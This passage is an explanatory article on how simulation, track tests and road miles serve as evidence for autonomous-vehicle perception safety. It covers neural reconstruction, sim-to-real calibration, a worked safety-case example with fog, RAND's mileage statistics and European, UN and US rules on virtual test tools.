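Neural reconstruction starts from a recorded drive instead of hand-built 3D models. In one common method, a program represents the street as millions of small, soft-edged blobs, each with a position, colour and opacity. It adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images, and can then render the street from new camera positions. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, uses such reconstructions for closed-loop tests. NeuroNCAP and CARLA's NuRec connection also use neural reconstruction. In the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 6 of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality used neural rendering.

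The rendered images are most reliable near the recorded path. If the simulated car swerves two metres to the left, the program has to render surfaces that the original camera captured poorly or not at all. Blurred edges and holes can then raise the uncertainty signal just as the car does something unusual. A monitor may seem to predict a crash when it is reacting to the poor image.

As a simple check, the tester first renders the recorded path and compares the frozen detector's output on the rendered images with its output on the originals. The tester then moves the camera sideways in half-metre steps, in a scene without danger, and records the uncertainty. If the uncertainty rises sharply at 1.5 metres, results from farther out are doubtful.

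Reconstruction also preserves the weather of the recording. A drive on a clear day doesn't show how the street looks in fog, so testers need another model to add it. They also lose some of CARLA's precise ground truth.

### Mixed reality

Mixed reality keeps the real camera, road and vehicle, and simulates only the objects that would be too dangerous or expensive to use. In the small-vehicle study, images with virtual obstacles had a structural similarity of 0.93 to the real images (identical images score 1), compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images. However, a high value was almost guaranteed because most of the mixed image came directly from the real camera.

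The virtual object is the part of the image that matters most for classification, and it is still rendered even when the street around it is real. A rendered pedestrian with overly sharp edges and the wrong shadow may be easier or harder to recognize than a real one. Testing the classifier on a real mannequin and then on its virtual copy at the same spot would show how much the rendering affects the score.

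Position errors are another limit. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the bounding boxes of real obstacles with those of their virtual copies. With one obstacle, the IoU ranged from 0.68 to 0.90. With two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 at a distance of 40 centimetres to 0.29 at 160 centimetres. A detector could therefore box a virtual obstacle perfectly and still miss the position of the real one.

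Mixed reality also requires a vehicle, a safe track and accurate position tracking, so it can't replace thousands of simulated runs. It suits smaller jobs, such as repeating the worst failures from CARLA to see which also occur with a real camera.

### Does simulated uncertainty predict real uncertainty?

Direct tests of this question are rare. The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 107 studies that compared sensor data or perception results. The eight measures these studies used most often cover detection accuracy, box or pixel overlap, and image similarity, but not calibration or uncertainty. NIST's stop-sign study recorded disagreement between detectors in its two road runs, but it had no simulated scenes matching those runs.

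Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, came close to directly testing whether simulated results carry over to real images. They used conformal prediction on 542 CARLA images, containing about 3,000 objects, to convert a classifier's confidence scores into estimates of the probability that it was right. To justify applying the same conversion to real driving images, they plotted the distributions of confidence scores from CARLA and from real images. The two distributions were similar, and they concluded that the datasets were identically distributed.

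The plot doesn't support that conclusion, because it included only correct predictions. A classifier could give a score of 0.9 to 100 objects in CARLA and 100 on the road, and be right about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. The plot would show perfect agreement, because all the correct predictions have the same score, even though the classifier is well calibrated in CARLA and badly overconfident on the road. Similar scores also don't prove that the images are alike. Bhatt and colleagues could have tested the conversion by labelling the real images and checking how often predictions with an estimated probability of, say, 80% were right.

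Other studies train models on simulated images and measure their calibration on real ones. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) adapted segmentation models from images of the game *Grand Theft Auto* to real street images from the Cityscapes dataset. They cut the ECE on the real images from 4.05% to 1.1% by combining models with different architectures or training images into an ensemble. *AUGCAL* (2023) used the same pair of datasets and changed the training method to reduce overconfidence on real images. These results suggest that developers can improve calibration on real images even when most of their labels come from a simulator. They don't show whether the ECE on simulated images would have predicted the ECE on real ones.

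Theory gives some reason to expect coverage to fall short on real images. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) concerns a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, with labels available only for synthetic images. The network makes larger errors on real images. If its confidence doesn't fall to match, a threshold set on synthetic images is too low to give the intended coverage on real ones, much like a clear-weather threshold in fog.

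A car's detector trained on photographs but calibrated in CARLA may show the opposite error. Rendered images may be harder for it than real ones, which would make the threshold too high and the prediction sets larger than necessary. Larger sets would be safer but less useful, because a planner that receives "stop sign or yield sign" too often will slow down for no reason. But simulated scenes that are too clean would lower the threshold, so the tester can't be certain of the error's direction in advance.

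Car developers can check simulated results more easily than spacecraft engineers because they can collect and label real images. If a CARLA threshold is meant to give 90% coverage, its real coverage is the share of labelled real images that score at or below it. If 300 images from separate streets give a coverage of 78%, the 95% interval runs from 73% to 82%, which rules out the intended 90%.

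## Using simulation results in a safety case

Suppose a CARLA test finds that a shuttle bus fails to brake in time for 1 in 500 pedestrians in fog. Before this result can support a claim about a real bus, the developer has to fit it into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim might be that the bus fails to brake in time for at most 30 of every million pedestrians who cross in front of it. To support that claim with simulation, the developer needs:

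- a stated ODD, which fixes the streets, speeds and weather that the claim covers
- a failure rate for each condition in the ODD
- the share of real encounters with pedestrians that occur in each condition
- evidence that the simulator gives roughly the right failure rate in each condition

CARLA can supply only the failure rates. The rest has to come from design decisions, weather and traffic records, and physical tests.

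### An example with three kinds of weather

The table uses invented figures for a bus that drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h in clear weather, rain and fog. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

overall rate = Σ (share of encounters in a condition × failure rate in that condition)

| Weather | Share of encounters | Simulated failures per million encounters in that weather | Contribution to the overall rate | Overall rate if this weather's true failure rate is four times higher |
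|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 29.0 |
| Rain | 9% | 20 | 1.8 | 29.0 |
| Fog | 1% | 2,000 | 20.0 | 83.6 |
| All | 100% | – | 23.6 | – |

The overall rate of 23.6 is below the limit of 30, so the claim appears to hold. But fog accounts for 85% of the total and only 1% of the encounters. If the simulator underestimated the clear-weather rate by a factor of four, the bus would still meet the limit, whereas the same error in fog would raise the overall rate to nearly three times the limit.

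The developer can also work out how accurate each simulated rate has to be. The true rate in clear weather or rain alone could be about 4.5 times the simulated rate before the total reached 30. In fog, it could be only 1.3 times the simulated rate. Most of the physical tests should therefore check the fog results, even though the bus will rarely drive in fog.

Random error alone could use up that margin. If the fog rate came from 20 failures in 10,000 simulated encounters and the other two rates were exact, the 95% interval for the total would be about 17 to 34. Simulating ten times as many encounters would lower the upper end to about 27, but it would not correct for fog that CARLA renders too thinly.

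The shares can also be wrong. If 2% of encounters happened in fog instead of 1%, the total would be 43.6. The shares should count encounters with pedestrians rather than hours of weather, because a car meets far more pedestrians in an hour of fog during the morning commute than in an hour of fog at 3 a.m. Weather records usually give visibility in metres, so the developer also has to match CARLA's unitless fog settings to those distances.

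A single category for fog may be too broad. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, but fog with a visibility of 900 metres won't hide a pedestrian 30 metres away. Suppose a tenth of the foggy encounters happen in dense fog and account for all the failures in fog. The failure rate in dense fog is then 2%, and the claim depends mainly on dense-fog encounters, which make up one in 1,000 of all encounters.

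Excluding fog from the ODD would prevent failures only when the bus recognizes fog and stops driving. If it missed the fog in one in ten foggy encounters, about 2 of the 20 failures would remain and the total would be about 5.6. The safety case would then need evidence of how reliably the bus recognizes fog. The camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not recognize it reliably.

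### Why road miles are slow evidence

A developer could avoid these problems by driving real vehicles and counting the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, calculated how long that would take. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

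The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of simulated runs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. For the same 20% improvement, the test would need 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, because these events are more common.

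Fleets have grown far beyond a hundred cars since then. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. According to its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

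This mileage is close to the RAND figure for deaths. At the 2013 average rate, 270 million miles of human driving would have led to about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that the cars were at least as safe. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures up to March 2026, covering about 220 million miles, show 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

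Large improvements can also be detected in fewer miles than RAND's best-known figures might suggest. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above, and it matters little for the 11 billion, because a fleet would have nearly a hundred deaths over that distance. But for an 82% reduction in injuries, RAND's formula gives only about 2 million miles, and the Gaussian approximation is useless there because the cars would cause only 0.3 injuries on average.

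The benchmark used for comparison matters as much as the mileage. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) advised that comparisons between self-driving systems should account for road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. About 90% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026 were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is rare or absent, so the record is weak evidence about driving in snow.

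An overall crash rate measured on the road already includes the local mix of weather, which is an advantage as long as the cars stay in that area. If the bus in the example moved to a city where 5% of encounters happened in fog, with the extra fog replacing clear weather, its overall failure rate would rise from 23.6 to about 104 per million. A developer could predict this increase before the move from separate failure rates for each condition, but not from the overall rate alone.

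Road miles also accumulate slowly compared with the pace of software updates. After a new detector replaces an old one, the earlier miles are only indirect evidence about the car's safety. Kalra and Paddock point out that verifying such changes statistically takes many millions more miles. A simulator can run the old and new versions through the same scenarios overnight.

### What simulation, tracks and roads each contribute

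The UN approach to validating automated driving combines all three kinds of test with audits of the manufacturer, according to *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023) by DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry. In *Certification of AVs*, a 2020 presentation on the same approach, Balcombe expected most scenarios to run in simulation. Testers would draw track tests from the same scenario database so that the results could be compared.

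For the bus, simulation provides enough encounters to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 500. It can also vary fog, darkness and parked vans together to show which combinations cause failures.

Track tests use the real camera, brakes and road surface, with a mannequin in place of a pedestrian. There are too few of them to measure a low failure rate, because even a bus that fails nearly 10% of the time could complete 30 runs without a failure. They are more useful for checking the simulator, because every run provides measurements to compare, such as the distance at which the bus first detects the mannequin or starts to brake. If the real bus detects the mannequin at 35 metres in artificial fog and the simulated bus detects it at 50, the simulated failure rate is probably too low.

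Track tests can also check for needless braking, which the claim about pedestrians doesn't cover. The European Union's test list includes a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h. In another test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. A developer who made the detector extremely sensitive could pass the first two tests but fail the third.

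Road tests show how common each kind of encounter is and reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate, but the tester can't choose when a pedestrian steps out in fog. Ordinary driving can still help validate the simulator. If a bus passes 2,000 pedestrians in fog without incident, its recordings show how far away it detected each one, and the tester can compare those distances with those in CARLA.

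### European rules on virtual test tools

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in a parking facility. Manufacturers must show that such a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Manufacturers must also address hazards that include missed and false detections.

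A manufacturer who uses simulation as evidence must also show that the whole set of simulation tools is credible. The authority looks at five properties:

- capability, meaning what the tools can do and what risks come with using them
- accuracy, or how well they reproduce real data
- correctness of the data and algorithms
- usability, which covers the training and experience that users need
- fitness for the ODD and the assessment in question

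To show that the simulation is accurate, the manufacturer chooses measures, runs matching real and simulated tests, and demonstrates that the results agree closely enough. The regulation suggests measuring detection rate, speed, time to collision and when braking starts. The manufacturer may validate the sensor model, the vehicle model and the surroundings separately or together. Doing both would make sense for the bus, because checking the camera model separately could miss an error that appears only when the bus brakes.

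The manufacturer then estimates how uncertainty in the inputs, settings and structure of the models affects the results. This includes separating the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of the simulator, rather than of a classifier. Depending on how uncertain the results are, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. In the example, a developer who could show only that the true failure rate in fog was no more than twice the simulated rate should use 4,000 failures per million instead of 2,000. The total would then be 43.6, and the claim would fail.

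The regulation sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer defines the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. All the evidence goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority reviews. The authority may also run its own physical tests. This flexibility is reasonable because a 20% error may be harmless in clear weather but serious in fog. However, the result depends heavily on how closely the authority examines the justification.

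Some of the requirements would be hard to meet with CARLA. The manufacturer must measure the variation in any model with random elements and be able to rerun it deterministically, but CARLA runs with the same seed can end differently. The manufacturer must also keep every version of the tools used to produce certification data, and trace each result to the version that produced it. A team that moved from CARLA 0.9.16 to version 1.0 would have to repeat at least part of the validation.

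The obligations continue after approval. Manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of crashes that cause injuries or serious damage. They have one month to report any vehicle that drove outside its ODD. Every year, they must show that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. For the bus, a few failures in light rain could show that the simulated failure rate of 20 per million in rain was wrong.

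### The UN regulations in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The forum voted twice on the same requirements because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle rules. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals. The US, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

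Neither vote had made the rules binding on manufacturers by early December 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, the text is still a draft, provisionally numbered 185. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force in late January 2027. The Emirates news agency WAM reported in June that this would take roughly a month (*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), which conflicts with the notice.

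The text under the 1998 agreement, a global technical regulation, applies to vehicles only once a country adopts it into its own law. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations.

Both texts require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must also show that their test methods are credible. This applies to track and road tests as well as simulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposed amendment from June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

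Draft guidance in the GlobalAutoRegs database also allows the authority to run its own confirmatory tests virtually, if the tests are within the scope and capability of the tools. For the bus, the authority could rerun the rain scenarios in the manufacturer's simulator, but it should not use the simulator for snow if the manufacturer validated it only in rain and fog.

*Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop on bringing virtual testing into UN vehicle rules more generally still had to agree on how to handle uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility. A separate UN regulation for driver-assistance systems, where a human remains responsible, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

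### What the United States requires

The US has no federal approval process for vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe. Companies that operate automated vehicles must also report certain crashes to NHTSA. States can add their own conditions, such as the permits California requires.

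The US voted for the global technical regulation in June 2026, but that didn't make it US law. NHTSA explained in its January *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a domestic process for adopting some or all of a new regulation. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. NHTSA also asked whether the draft would conflict with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation. Unless the domestic process leads to a federal rule, a US developer can use CARLA results in a safety case without having to show a federal regulator that the simulator is credible.

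### Standards for perception limits

Four voluntary standards offer more specific guidance on perception. None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a detector.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Developers look for functional insufficiencies, such as a detector's weakness with low contrast, and for the triggering conditions that expose them, such as fog. They then reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A sweep of CARLA's fog settings helps with the known scenarios, and a failure search or road testing helps find unknown ones.

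ISO 34502, also from 2022, provides a framework for choosing test scenarios. It separates difficulties in perception from difficulties caused by other traffic and by vehicle control. Developers can therefore first test how perception handles a low sun or a partly hidden pedestrian, then add a difficult traffic situation.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI components in road vehicles. Developers have to define what the component must do safely, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, and analyse the errors that remain. If the bus's detector was trained on images without fog, the developer would have to address that gap under this standard.

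UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer has to explain which objects and conditions the perception system must recognize, how it handles unfamiliar ones, and why the evidence is sufficient. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. The bus company could track the share of encounters in fog, since a rise from 1% to 2% would invalidate its claim.

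### How much weight simulation should carry

Simulation companies want regulators and manufacturers to rely more on simulation. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, writing for the driving simulator company rFpro, describes simulation as an essential pillar of the safety case under the new UN rules. The title was premature, since the rules are not yet in force, and rFpro stands to profit from them. But Kalra and Paddock, who were not selling a simulator, concluded from a statistical argument that developers can't establish safety before release by driving alone and need other methods, including simulation.

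Researchers including Vassilev et al. and Lambertenghi et al. urge caution about simulated results. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new regulations, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, described them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain even with better methods.

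Their disagreement is largely about extrapolation. Developers most need simulation for situations too rare or dangerous to test physically, and for the same reason they have little real data to check it against. The European regulation requires manufacturers to validate enough scenarios that the tools will behave the same way outside the validated set. This consistency is plausible for a pedestrian at 40 metres if the simulator was accurate at 30 and 50, but much harder to defend for dense fog at night if the only real tests took place in light fog by day.

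A gradual release limits the harm if the extrapolation is wrong. The bus could start by driving itself in clear weather and rain. A driver would take over in fog, while the bus's cameras collect real foggy images to compare with CARLA's. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programmes along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

The EU's limit on small production runs, at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, has a similar effect. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission prepares to lift it first for automated valet parking, where vehicles may drive at most 30 km/h. Even a capped fleet can gather evidence quickly, since 1,500 vehicles driving around the clock at 25 mph, as RAND assumes, would cover about 329 million miles in a year, although real vehicles also spend time parked.
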